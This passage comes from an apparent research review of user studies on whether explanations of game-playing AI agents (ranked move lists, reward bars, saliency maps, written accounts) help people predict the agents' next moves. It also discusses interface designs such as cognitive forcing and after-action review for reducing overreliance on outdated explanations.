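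Buçinca and colleagues argue that people have to study an AI's explanation to predict its decision from it, but can skip the explanation and accept the AI's recommendation when making their own decision. In an in-person study that supports this, 11 people had to think aloud while making their own decisions, and eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking about the explanations made participants pay more attention to them. If so, the written reasons that Hamid and colleagues required for every prediction may have had a similar effect.

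The two tasks differed in other ways that could each account for part of the reversal in preferences. Different people did each task. The proxy group earned $2 for about seven minutes, while the decision-makers earned $5 for about ten and saw explanations that included the AI's recommendation.

Unlike the proxy task with meals, the board-game task also lets viewers predict Blue's move without looking at the list, much as people judging a meal can ignore an explanation. The task therefore allows the shortcuts that Buçinca and colleagues expect in real decisions. But with nothing at stake, viewers may copy from the list more than they otherwise would, or they may study it more closely because the researchers have asked them to assess the agent. It therefore isn't clear whether the task overstates or understates overreliance.

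Paying people for accurate predictions would give them a reason to try, but their predictions still wouldn't affect the game. A more realistic test would let viewers stop Blue before it moves. Viewers could lose a point for each intervention and gain several for stopping a serious mistake. A viewer who wrongly expects Blue to follow its old list might lose a point trying to prevent a move that Blue was never going to make, or fail to stop a real mistake. Researchers could run both tasks on the same positions. If outdated lists increase prediction error but don't lead to worse interventions, the prediction task overstates the practical harm.

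## Do explanations help or hurt prediction in other studies?

In three other experiments, people predicted an agent's next move with and without explanations. Predictions clearly improved in the most recent one, which used written accounts of the agent's behaviour. In the two experiments with charts and heat maps, explanations had little reliable effect in either direction, though some groups predicted particular moves badly. None of the researchers checked whether the explanation people had seen still fitted the situation they were predicting, so the results are only indirect evidence about outdated lists.

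### A tank game with four choices

The oldest of the three studies took place in September and October 2018. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues first described it in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) and gave a fuller account in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020). It used the game Four Towers, which also provided the example scores in earlier sections. Most of the 124 participants were students in subjects other than computer science, and none had taken an AI course.

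The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map and has to attack one of four objects around it. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its friends are damaged. Once it destroys something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health.

The experiment had four groups of about 30 people. One group saw *reward bars*, which split the agent's estimate for each possible attack into six parts, such as the points it expected for damaging an enemy fort. There were four possible attacks, so this group saw 24 bars. Another group saw *saliency maps*, heat maps of the features that most affected the agent's estimate. The software made these maps by changing one feature at a time, such as an object's size or health, and measuring how much the estimate changed. The third group saw both the bars and the maps, and the fourth saw neither.

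Participants predicted 14 decisions. Each time, they saw only the current map, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack, and wrote down why. After answering, they saw the attack and the explanation for it.

When people made a prediction, they could no longer see the last explanation, which usually described a different map. They could not do well by copying the agent's favourite target from the previous decision, so the explanations could help only by teaching them something about the agent that held across maps. The experiment therefore tests what people learn from explanations, and provides little evidence about whether they copy from them.

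### Better descriptions of the agent

After the last decision, participants described how the agent worked. They could earn full marks by stating four basic ideas: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies before friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. People given both explanations scored significantly higher than people given neither (p = .005). The reported figures imply a gap of about 23 points out of 100.

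Four groups form six pairs, so a large difference could appear by chance in any of six comparisons. Multiplying the p-value by six corrects for this and still gives about .03. The evidence that explanations improved descriptions is therefore stronger here than in the study of the top-five list.

The reward bars also helped some people notice a subtle flaw in the agent. During training it had occasionally attacked its friends at random, so it expected to lose points for harming them even when it was attacking an enemy. Only eight participants mentioned this, and all eight had seen the bars. Half of all participants had the bars, so the probability of that split arising by chance is less than 1 in 200.

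### Did two explanations overload people?

Predictions didn't follow the same pattern. At decisions 6, 9 and 11, people with both explanations had the lowest accuracy and people with neither had the highest. Anderson and colleagues suggest that people given both had too much to take in.

The researchers have some evidence that participants with both explanations were under strain. Participants had eight minutes for each decision after the first, and this group ran out of time 17 times, against 10 times for the other three groups together. They also felt more rushed than the researchers expected from adding up the separate effects of the bars and the maps (p = .015). But the researchers acknowledge that this comparison is flawed, because people with both explanations could look at four rows of saliency maps, while people with only the maps saw one. People with both therefore had more material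 than the bars-only and maps-only displays combined, so some extra strain was to be expected.

The time pressure also lasted the whole session, so it doesn't explain why accuracy fell at those three decisions in particular. At decisions 10 and 12, the group with both explanations was the most accurate of the four, but even that group did no better than random guessing (25%).

Chance could easily produce a pattern like the one at decisions 6, 9 and 11. With four groups, there are 12 combinations of best and worst group. If the groups were equally good, the probability that at least one combination would occur at three or more of the 14 decisions is about 85%, ignoring ties and assuming that the decisions are independent. For the particular combination that Anderson and colleagues report, it is about 10%. They didn't test the differences in accuracy for significance.

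One of their examples can also be read another way. At decision 6, the agent attacked an enemy with little health. A participant who saw no explanations predicted this correctly and wrote that the target had "the lowest health of all of the enemy objects". A participant who saw both explanations chose a different target, partly because the agent "attacks enemies with more HP" (health points). Under the researchers' scoring scheme, that statement is a correct general description of the agent.

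This participant may have been overloaded, but they may also have applied a generally true rule to an exception, as people may have done at Move 9 of the board game. One participant's answer isn't enough to tell how often this happened, but the researchers could count such cases in the written reasons they collected for every prediction.

### Partial credit didn't reveal an effect

Koujalgi and colleagues later reanalysed these predictions to see whether right-or-wrong scoring had hidden a difference. They added up each participant's losses over all 14 decisions and found no significant difference among the four groups in loss in rank (p = .59) or loss in value (p = .87).

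They also tried to predict participants' performance from the features of each map, such as whether it contained an enemy tank, and from which explanations participants had seen. They repeatedly dropped the variable that contributed least, starting with the explanations. When they compared each group's votes with the agent's ranking, the group that saw both explanations scored best or tied for best at 10 of the 14 decisions, more often than any other group. Many of those were ties, but the result doesn't suggest that seeing both explanations generally hurt prediction.

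Combining all 14 decisions can hide opposite effects, as Anderson and colleagues had already pointed out. The groups were also small, with about 30 people in each, so a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations and would often miss a smaller one. The reanalysis is good evidence against a large overall effect, but explanations may still have helped or hurt prediction at particular decisions.

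### Where the reward bars seemed to help

Decisions 3, 4 and 7 involved enemy tanks. Many people expected the agent to attack a tank that threatened a friendly city, but the agent attacked tanks only when there was no other enemy. At all three decisions, the two groups with reward bars were the most accurate.

The bars showed six kinds of reward, none of them for damaging an enemy tank, so someone who had studied the bars could infer that the agent had little reason to attack one. This inference would hold on every map. One participant who saw the bars wrote that destroying an enemy base would earn the agent more points than destroying a tank.

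The improvement was small. At decisions 4 and 7, no group did better than random guessing. Nineteen people got decision 4 right, and about 13 of them had seen the bars. If the bars made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 17% of the time.

The pattern across decisions is more persuasive. Excluding one decision that nearly everyone predicted correctly, the two groups with bars ranked first and second on only three decisions, about as often as chance would produce. But those were exactly the three decisions with enemy tanks. This fits what the bars could have taught people, though the researchers noticed it only after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment.

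### Looking at the explanation instead of the map

In the written reasons for their predictions, participants who saw only the reward bars mentioned the current map less often than the other three groups did (p = .0007). Their rate was the lowest at 10 of the 14 decisions, on average 10.6 percentage points below the next lowest. The differences among the other three groups were not significant.

This gives some support to the idea that an explanation can draw attention away from the situation, which may account for some of the harm the top-five list did. But the people who mentioned the map least did not do worst at decisions 6, 9 and 11, and there is no clear sign that their predictions suffered overall. Anderson and colleagues also didn't track participants' eyes, so they could judge attention only from the written reasons.

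These participants often imagined the next explanation. They asked which target would have the tallest bars and predicted that the agent would attack it. People with reward bars did this much more often than people with only saliency maps (p = .00005). They tried to work out new scores for the current map instead of relying on the old ones, as someone reusing an outdated list would. They could still get the new scores wrong, but their approach suggests that people don't automatically treat an explanation of one decision as a forecast of the next, at least when the old explanation is no longer on the screen and plainly belongs to another map.

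### Eight combinations of charts

The board-game experiment by Koujalgi and colleagues is closer to the study of the top-five list, because participants could look at the agent's previous scores while making each prediction. The researchers randomly assigned 86 participants to eight groups of about 11 people and gave each group a different combination of the three charts described earlier. Participants watched the agent play three games, then predicted four of its moves in another.

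The Best-to-Worst chart is the closest to a top-five list. The table gives the average loss in value for five of the eight groups, where lower is better.

| Charts | Prediction 1 | Prediction 2 | Prediction 3 | Prediction 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .100 | .078 | .021 | .024 |
| Best-to-Worst | .064 | .073 | .004 | .168 |
| On-the-Board | .066 | .065 | .080 | 0 |
| Best-to-Worst and On-the-Board | .136 | .081 | .052 | 0 |
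| All three | .065 | .075 | .027 | .113 |

The only significant result was a difference in loss in rank among the eight groups on the first prediction (p = .0423). People with the Best-to-Worst and On-the-Board charts did worst, naming squares that ranked on average about 15 places below the agent's choice, compared with about 11 places for people with no charts. Without the group that had those two charts, the remaining differences were not significant (p = .681).

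That last step shows which group stood out, but it doesn't establish that those two charts are worse than no charts, because removing the most extreme group tends to weaken any result of this kind. There were also four predictions, and multiplying the p-value by four to account for this gives about .17.

Overload does not explain this result well. People with only one of the two charts had lower losses at the first prediction than people with none, which would fit the idea that each chart helps alone but both together are too much. But people with all three charts did about as well as those with one. If the amount of information had been the problem, they should have done at least as badly as people with two.

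When people saw the Best-to-Worst chart, the loss was smaller than with no charts at the third prediction (.004 against .021) and larger at the fourth (.168 against .024). This pattern resembles the double effect of the top-five list, but Koujalgi and colleagues didn't test the contrast, and it could be due to one person. The game had also changed by the fourth move, because the agent could now win immediately.

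In a group of 11, an average loss of .168 means a total of about 1.85. The largest possible loss is 2, so a single participant who missed the winning move and named an almost worthless square could account for all of it. The ranks fit this explanation, since the group's average loss of 2.8 places totals about 31, which is what one person would lose by naming the square ranked 32nd. The individual answers would show whether this happened, but the averages alone are no evidence that a ranked chart misleads people.

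### Written accounts improved predictions

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* reports the clearest benefit. In it, agents search a 20-room building for victims. A medic rescues the victims, and an engineer clears the rubble that may hide them. Some agents explore every room before doing anything else, some deal with rubble and victims as they find them, and some follow a fixed route and ignore both.

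The researchers first trained a decision tree, a branching set of yes-or-no rules, to imitate the agent. They then picked out the rules that led to a particular action and used a language model to turn them into a short written explanation. If all of those rules were about whether a room was unexplored and none were about rubble, the explanation could describe the engineer as exploring.

For each prediction question, the 29 participants watched an animation of an agent and predicted its next action. They then read an explanation, marked anything in it that seemed false or illogical, and predicted again. Each explanation came from the method above, a language model that had seen examples of the agent's behaviour but not the rules, a template that put the rules into words, or a human expert.

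People predicted significantly better with the new accounts than with no explanation. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper reports it inconsistently. The main text gives an odds ratio of about 4.0, while the appendix gives 14.15 and lists 4.0 for the comparison with the template. If people got half of their predictions right without an explanation, an odds ratio of 4.0 would mean they got 80% right with the new accounts, and 14.15 would mean 93%.

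People predicted significantly better with the new accounts than with either the template or the accounts based on examples. They had a second try with all three, so the second try doesn't explain this difference, though it could explain part of any gain over no explanation. The template contained the same rules as the new accounts, so the advantage over it probably came from what the language model did with those rules, such as naming the strategy they implied.

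The paper also reports no significant difference between the new accounts and the expert's (p = .455). This is weak evidence that the two are equally good, because the test used only the 16 cases where one kind of account led to a correct answer and the other didn't. A p-value of .455 corresponds to a 10 to 6 split of those cases.

Participants predicted much better with the new accounts than with the ones based on examples, but they showed no significant preference for the new ones. In interviews, some participants said that an account didn't match the agent's strategy but that they still liked it as much or more. Participants also couldn't reliably identify false statements.

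### When an account runs out

The experiment with people didn't separate out situations where the agent was about to change what it was doing. But the researchers ran a related test in which GPT-4 explained an agent's current action and then used that explanation to predict the next one. An expert checked 20 predictions for each kind of situation.

The hardest cases to predict were moves that fitted both exploring and rescuing but led to different next steps. When the agent was exploring, GPT-4 predicted its next action correctly 90% of the time with the rules, 5% with examples of the agent's behaviour, and 30% with neither. Without the rules, GPT-4 tended to predict that any agent in a disaster would be rescuing people.

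The rule-based accounts did worse when the agent was about to complete its goal. For agents that rescued victims and cleared rubble as they went, GPT-4 got 40% of these predictions right using the accounts, compared with 75% using examples and 65% using neither. According to the researchers, the rules behind an action describe the agent's current goal, so they are little help in predicting what the agent will do next if that action achieves the goal.

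This is the closest thing in these studies to an outdated explanation. The account of the engineer clearing a pile of rubble is still true after the rubble has gone, but it no longer indicates where the engineer is heading. The evidence is thin, however, because the difference between 40% and 75% is only eight correct predictions against 15. A Fisher exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about .054 if the two sets of predictions are independent. The result was reversed for agents that explored first, where 80% of predictions were correct with the rules and at most 50% without them. A language model made these predictions, so they don't show what people would do.

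For agents with a fixed route, the rule-based explanations were right about the strategy 80% of the time, but GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly only 40% of the time. Knowing that an agent follows a fixed route doesn't help much in predicting its next action unless the route is also known.

### Do general patterns carry over better than rankings?

The results suggest that they often do. A strategy such as exploring first, or a preference such as ignoring tanks, can apply to positions the viewer has never seen, while a ranking of squares or targets applies to only one position. Each written account explained a single decision, as the top-five list does, but could also show people what kind of agent they were watching. The reward bars could do this to some extent, because the kinds of reward stayed the same even though the bars changed with every map.

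But a general statement can also fail in a new situation. It may be true but not determine the next move, as with the fixed route. It may have exceptions, as with the tank that usually prefers healthy enemies. Or the agent may reach the point where its behaviour changes.

The exploring engineer is an example of this last case. "The engineer is exploring" leads to good predictions only until the engineer has visited every room. "The engineer explores every room and then clears the rubble" also describes a general pattern, but it continues to work after that. It includes the condition that ends the exploring, so it would help a viewer anticipate the change.

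A general account is not necessarily safer than a ranking. A viewer who still trusts "the engineer is exploring" after the last room makes much the same mistake as one who trusts an old list of squares. The general account may stay accurate for longer, but viewers may also find it harder to tell when it is out of date, because it contains no scores or squares to compare with the current position.

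We can't tell from these three experiments how large the advantage is, because they differ in the game, the number of options, the form of the explanation and whether it was on the screen during the prediction. The people who read written accounts were also watching agents with a few simple strategies, which are easy to describe in a sentence. Blue would be harder to describe that way, because its choices come from a network's estimates for 36 squares. A fair comparison, which none of these experiments included, would give some people a general account and others a ranking for the same decisions, including decisions where the situation had just changed.

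### Predicting agents built on language models

Many current agents are language models that write out reasons or a plan before they act. Researchers can test whether this text helps people by asking them to predict what the model would do in a slightly different situation. How well the text supports such predictions is often called its *counterfactual simulatability*. For an agent, researchers could show people its plan, change something the plan depends on, and ask what the agent will do next.

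None of the experiments in this section tested people with an outdated plan. In the building search, a language model wrote the explanations, but the agents followed simple programmed strategies. The closest study of language-model agents, *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (Orner, Maksimov and colleagues, 2024), measured people's choices and ratings instead of their predictions.

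In one of their games, three robbery suspects exchange private messages and then declare each of the others innocent or guilty. GPT-4 played the suspects with different personalities, such as a con artist or a politician. Thirty-three people chose which of two messages a suspect should send, before and after seeing an explanation. The explanation showed how much each player could expect to gain from a message and which players shared interests. In 73% of cases people moved towards the message with the higher expected value, and in 5% they moved away from it.

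This shows that the explanations influenced people, but not that they helped people understand the agents better. The explanation in effect revealed which message had the higher expected value, so people could follow it without being able to predict anyone's reply. Orner and colleagues found that when language models took the place of the human participants, they also followed the explanations in most cases.

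Their other experiment used the strategy game Diplomacy, in which seven powers compete for control of Europe. It included a display that came closer to a forecast. For each move a player might make, the researchers simulated the next turn many times and showed each opponent's most common response. The simulation started from the current position, so this display, unlike the top-five list, was up to date when people saw it.

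This method is hard to apply to language-model agents because they rarely write exactly the same message twice, so there may be no most common response to show. Orner and colleagues instead had the model choose the most probable piece of text at each step, but the resulting message can still be unlikely overall. If a message involves ten choices and the most probable option has an 80% chance each time, the full sequence will occur only about 11% of the time. They found that choosing text this way sometimes produced outcomes that were improbable when the agents played with their usual degree of randomness. They warned that the display could mislead people and left it out of the experiment with the three suspects, partly for that reason.

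Unlike a top-five list, an agent's own plan is a statement about the future, so people can reasonably read it as a forecast until the agent has a reason to change it. They might therefore rely on an outdated plan more than on an outdated list. They might also notice more easily that a plan is outdated, since it often names the thing it depends on, such as a file that turns out not to exist. These studies give no evidence either way. The older ones also used small game-playing networks, and the two with language models used GPT-4 and earlier systems, which are now several generations old.

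### Results by study

| Study | Explanation | What it described | Effect on prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, 124 people, tank game | Reward bars, saliency maps or both | Previous decisions, usually on other maps | Both together went with the lowest accuracy at three decisions, and the bars with higher accuracy at three others; no significant overall effect in the reanalysis |
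| Koujalgi and colleagues, 86 people, board game | Eight combinations of charts, including none | The agent's scores at earlier moves | One pair of charts did worst at the first prediction (p = .0423 across all groups); no other significant difference |
| *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, 29 people, building search | Written accounts | One decision, often with the strategy behind it | Clear improvement, though the paper gives conflicting figures for its size |
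| Orner and colleagues, 23 people in Diplomacy and 33 in the suspects game | Expected gains, shared interests and, in Diplomacy, likely responses | Possible next moves and the relations between players | Not measured; people moved towards the options with higher expected value |

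## How can explanations be designed to mislead less?

The most direct way to fix an outdated list is to update it as soon as Red has replied. Blue's network has to score the new board before Blue moves, so the interface could show those scores to viewers. They could then predict Blue's move by picking the square with the top score, and would be wrong only when Blue didn't play its first choice. However, researchers would learn almost nothing from these predictions about how well viewers understood Blue.

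Prediction studies hide the agent's current scores from participants, but a designer whose users just need to know what the agent will do next has no reason to hide them. If the agent can wait a few seconds, the simplest design is to show the intended move and let the user stop it.

Some users have to predict an agent's behaviour from what they have already learned about it, so they need explanations that teach them something about how it will act in future. A car that has to brake for a pedestrian has no time to ask its passenger, and someone deciding whether to let an agent play for them next week can't look up its scores for game positions that haven't come up yet.

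### Who needs to predict the agent?

Hamid and colleagues suggest that their participants had little need to predict Blue, because the task was to understand and describe it. If so, the worse predictions are a poor reason to reject the redesign.

The argument fails for anyone who has to step in before an agent makes a mistake. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge et al., 2022) gives the example of a test pilot who must decide when a human should override the AI in a new aircraft. The pilot has to judge what the AI will do in conditions it hasn't met yet, so a good description of its past decisions isn't enough.

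It may be enough, though, for the pilot to know which kinds of situation the AI handles badly, without predicting every movement of the controls. Similarly, a study using the board game could test whether viewers know enough to intervene by asking them whether Blue will block a threat, instead of which of the 36 squares it will take.

People may also use an explanation for something its designer didn't intend. A viewer might read the top-five list to understand Blue's last move, then use it to guess the next one. Safeguards against this that are easy to add are worth including even in an interface that isn't meant to support prediction.

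### Marking the list as old

The easiest safeguard is a clearer label. "Top 5 Moves" could become "Blue's options before it played D2", with a small picture of the board at that point. This should help viewers who think the list shows Blue's current options, but it would do little for those who know the list is old and assume it still applies.

Colour could also show when scores are out of date. In the Best-to-Worst chart, the newest scores are dark and turn pale when Blue moves again. So while viewers are predicting, the darkest scores are for a board that Red has already changed. The interface could fade these scores and the top-five list as soon as Red replies, and cross out any listed squares that are now occupied. Hamid and colleagues didn't test any of these changes. The main drawback is that faded numbers are harder to read for people still studying the last move.

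A stronger measure is to warn viewers when the position has changed enough to make the list unreliable. The software could score the new board and show a warning if all the remaining listed squares are now much worse than the best move. This would partly give away the answer, because if the warning were always right, viewers could infer from its absence that at least one of the few squares left on the list was still good. That would be a problem in a test of understanding, though not in a product.

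A warning based on the rules of the game, such as "Red can now win in one move", wouldn't reveal Blue's scores. But it would still lead most viewers to predict that Blue will block, and it would miss slower changes.

How much a warning helps depends heavily on its accuracy. In the earlier invented example, the list is good 80% of the time, and the average error is 0.02 for following a good list, 0.70 for following an outdated one and 0.12 for ignoring it. Suppose the viewer follows the list unless a warning appears, and the warning appears needlessly in 10% of quiet positions. If it catches 90% of the changed positions, the average error falls to about 0.06. If it catches only half, the error is about 0.11, barely below the 0.12 for ignoring the list. The error could be even higher if viewers stop checking the board because they expect the software to do it.

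*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments on AI advice in a medical context, in which warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI system's biases. The comparison with the top-five list is loose, because those warnings concerned errors by the AI, whereas a warning about the list would have to alert viewers that the situation has changed.

### Showing how the ranking changes

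Viewers might trust the list less if they could see how quickly earlier lists went out of date. Evidently, though, just showing Blue's past scores is not enough. Both versions of the interface that Hamid and colleagues tested already had charts of those scores, and Koujalgi and colleagues compared the charts and found no reliable benefit for prediction.

Viewers had to work out for themselves how well each list had predicted the following move. The interface could do this for them with a line such as "Blue's next move was on the previous list 3 times out of 4". Viewers would then know roughly how often the list includes the next move, but not whether it will this time. A good record could even encourage them to copy from the list just as a threat appears.

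A more informative display would show how Blue's choice depends on Red's reply. Before Red moves, the software could try each possible reply and record what Blue would do. With seven pieces on the board there are 29 replies, so a top-five list for each would add up to 145 entries. Since showing many explanations may overload people, the display would have to group the replies. For example, it might show that Blue plays E2 after most of them but H4 if Red plays H3.

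Showing branches for Red's possible replies would teach viewers when Blue changes course, which a single ranking can't do. But it would again give away the answer, because one branch will match Red's actual reply. Researchers could avoid this by showing branches only for earlier moves and then testing viewers on a new position.

Some agents already calculate such branches to choose their moves. Khanna and colleagues studied one that predicts its own action, the opponent's action and the resulting position, then repeats the process from there. They showed people part of this *search tree*. But an agent's forecasts can be wrong. The agent once predicted that two soldiers of a certain type would appear in a single round, although the only building that could produce them made at most one per round. People who treated that branch as reliable would have learned something false, so such a display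 needs to show whose forecast it is and how often such forecasts have come true.

### Making people think before they see the list

Another approach keeps the same list but changes when people see it. *Cognitive forcing* is the usual name for measures that interrupt a quick judgment and make people think before they accept an answer. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose.

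Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 online participants. Participants saw photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each, and replaced it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. Each choice had about ten options. A simulated AI suggested answers and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing another ingredient.

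In the ordinary designs, the suggestion and its explanation appeared immediately, sometimes with a statement of the AI's confidence. The three forcing designs made people click a button to see the suggestion, make their own decision first, or wait 30 seconds. Some participants had no AI. Each person used two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each, three of which the AI got wrong.

| Result | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
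|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient the AI wrongly suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, people using the ordinary designs chose the right ingredient to remove in only 8% of answers, compared with 49% without any AI. The forcing designs closed a little under half of that gap. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so the results give no reason to prefer the 30-second wait to a simple button.

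Forcing didn't improve results across all questions. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so the averages imply that when the AI was right, people removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and about 67% of the time with the forcing designs. This rough calculation from adjusted averages suggests that people also rejected some good advice. A forcing design for the top-five list could likewise reduce the benefit viewers get in quiet positions.

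### Who benefited, and did they like it?

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary designs (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also rated the forcing designs slightly lower on trust and preference, but these differences were not significant. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

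The researchers also split participants by *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys demanding thought. They concluded that forcing mainly helped people who scored high on this measure. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely correct answers from 2% to 11% among high scorers. The increase among low scorers, from 3% to 6%, wasn't significant.

The groups were much closer on the first of the two choices, where high scorers went from 8% to 29% and low scorers from 9% to 26%. Buçinca and colleagues analysed the groups separately, and a significant result in only one group doesn't establish that the effects differ. The unequal benefit is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests.

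People who scored high on need for cognition also liked and trusted the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while low scorers rated the two about the same. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter measures might therefore suit low scorers, who may gain more from them and not mind them.

### Would the same designs work for a top-five list?

Asking viewers for a prediction before showing them the list seems the most promising of the three. Researchers also do this to measure reliance. A viewer who has already spotted the need to block at H4 should be less likely to switch to E2 after seeing the list. However, asking first takes extra time on every move, including the many where the list would have helped.

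Hiding the list behind a button would take less time. Hamid and colleagues point out that the list was always on screen, which encouraged everyone to read it. They also cite Millecamp and colleagues' study of a recommender system, in which people with a low need for cognition opened explanations when a recommendation surprised them or they wanted something specific.

That habit would suit the board game well. A viewer surprised by Blue's move would open the list right afterwards, while it is still up to date, and the interface could close it when Red replies. But people who like to gather a lot of information before acting would have to look for it, and they are the people the redesign was meant to help.

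Either design might improve predictions, but that is a conjecture. In the meal task, the aim was to make people think harder about the AI's suggestion and explanation. But in the board game, thinking harder about an outdated list wouldn't reveal Red's threat, so a forcing design there has to direct people's attention to the board.

Cognitive forcing may also help less when people predict an agent's moves than it did in the meal task. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting an AI's output is itself a strong form of cognitive forcing, yet the group with the list still did badly at Move 9. People who use an agent in everyday life don't have to predict its every move, so forcing might help them more than it would help participants in a prediction study.

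### Has cognitive forcing held up?

More recent results are mixed. In their 2026 review, Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the measures that improved appropriate reliance, but they report that several others had no effect or a negative one.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on psychiatric violence-risk decisions (n = 373) in which three forcing measures didn't reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The measures did especially poorly with people low in need for cognition, which counts against the hope that stricter measures would suit that group. *AI Watchdog* mentions the experiment only in passing and doesn't describe the measures, so it is hard to tell whether they failed because of the type of decision or because of how they were designed.

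The timing of interruptions may matter. In *Adjust for Trust*, forced pauses reduced overreliance and improved decisions when the software added them only while people's trust was high. When trust was low, a ten-second message saying that the AI was thinking didn't stop people from rejecting good advice. For the board game, this suggests interrupting viewers only when they are likely to copy from an outdated list, which again requires software that can detect a changed position.

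The wording of the interruption may matter too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied AI systems that write a plan before carrying out a task. They had 214 people review plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error (a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps). Participants judged whether the work was ready to use, answered any questions assigned to their group, and then judged it again.

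One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both, and a fourth did neither. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase mental effort. Asking both questions didn't help further and may have done harm. But people thought the what-if question was more helpful, so their opinions were again a poor guide to what worked.

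A similar question for the board game would be "What has to be true of the board for E2 to be Blue's best move?" A viewer who answers that Red must have no immediate threat has a reason to look for one. But Ghosh and colleagues asked people to judge a plan's quality rather than predict what the AI would do, and the plans in their study were faulty from the start. So their results don't show whether the same question would help someone notice that a once-good plan or ranking has become outdated.

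### Reviewing an agent's decisions step by step

A more thorough procedure, *After-Action Review for AI* (AAR/AI), adapts a method the US Army developed for discussing what went well and badly in training. A facilitator first explains the setting and the agent's objective. For each decision, the group reviews what should have happened, what did happen, why, and what they can learn from it. At the end, they draw lessons from the decisions as a whole. In earlier qualitative studies by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, participants said the procedure helped them organise their thoughts about an agent.

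Khanna and colleagues tested a version of it with 65 people who had played real-time strategy games but had never taken an AI class. The participants watched an AI play a simplified StarCraft II battle, which paused at two decisions. Everyone predicted what the AI would build, watched what it did, and then searched the same explanation for faults. The explanation was the search tree described above, which contained ten bugs. In one, the agent predicted that a damaged base would regain health, which the game doesn't allow.

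Both groups described what the AI had done, but the 33 people in the AAR/AI group also had to write why they thought it had made each decision and what they would change. They went through the explanation one row at a time, answered the same kinds of questions about each problem, and could label each problem. The other 32 people wrote only the description and could search in any order.

The AAR/AI group found 23% of the bugs on average, compared with 8% for the other group. The AAR/AI group also reported about twice as many problems (13.2 against 6.3) without being less accurate. By Khanna and colleagues' measure, 18% of its reports described real bugs, compared with 12% for the other group (p = .046). The procedure clearly helped, but people using it still missed most of the bugs, and most of their reports were wrong.

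The AAR/AI group also spent significantly more time on both decisions, which may account for some of their success. They didn't report a significantly higher workload, though 14 of the 65 participants didn't finish that questionnaire. The experiment can't separate the effects of the extra questions, the row-by-row search and the labels.

Khanna and colleagues measured how well people found faults, and used the predictions only to get them thinking about the AI's reasoning. AAR/AI may not prevent overreliance on an old list. Hamid and colleagues asked both of their groups AAR/AI questions after each game, but the list still seemed to mislead some people at Move 13 of Game 3, after two such reviews. Reviewing a past decision makes people examine that decision more closely, but preparing them for the next one might require a question about the future, such as which replies by Red would make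 Blue give up on E2.

Software can help with this kind of review. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes a tool that replays a mission from the human's and the agent's points of view while the user asks a language model about the agent. In its example, the agent keeps chopping wood after the human has enough to build a house, and the human asks which phase of the decision tree the agent was in. Learning what ends that phase would help the human predict when the agent will stop. But the language model relies on a written description of the agent, and people in the building-search study couldn't reliably tell when a written account was false.

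### Practice with feedback

Hamid and colleagues also suggest designing explanations that let people practise predicting, but they don't say how. Participants in their own study received feedback on 17 predictions and did not clearly improve.

Viewers could practise predicting how a reply changes Blue's top-five list. A viewer might see the same board and list twice, once followed by a quiet reply and once by a threat. After each prediction, the interface would show the old list beside Blue's new one, so the viewer could see which squares had kept their value and which reply had made the difference. In an ordinary game, these comparisons come in no particular order, and many moves pass without a useful one.

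Researchers would have to test viewers afterwards on new positions, without showing them the current scores, to check that they had learned how Blue responds rather than memorised the examples. Training also takes time that occasional users may not want to give. People would have to practise with the version of the agent they will later use, because an update can change which moves it makes.
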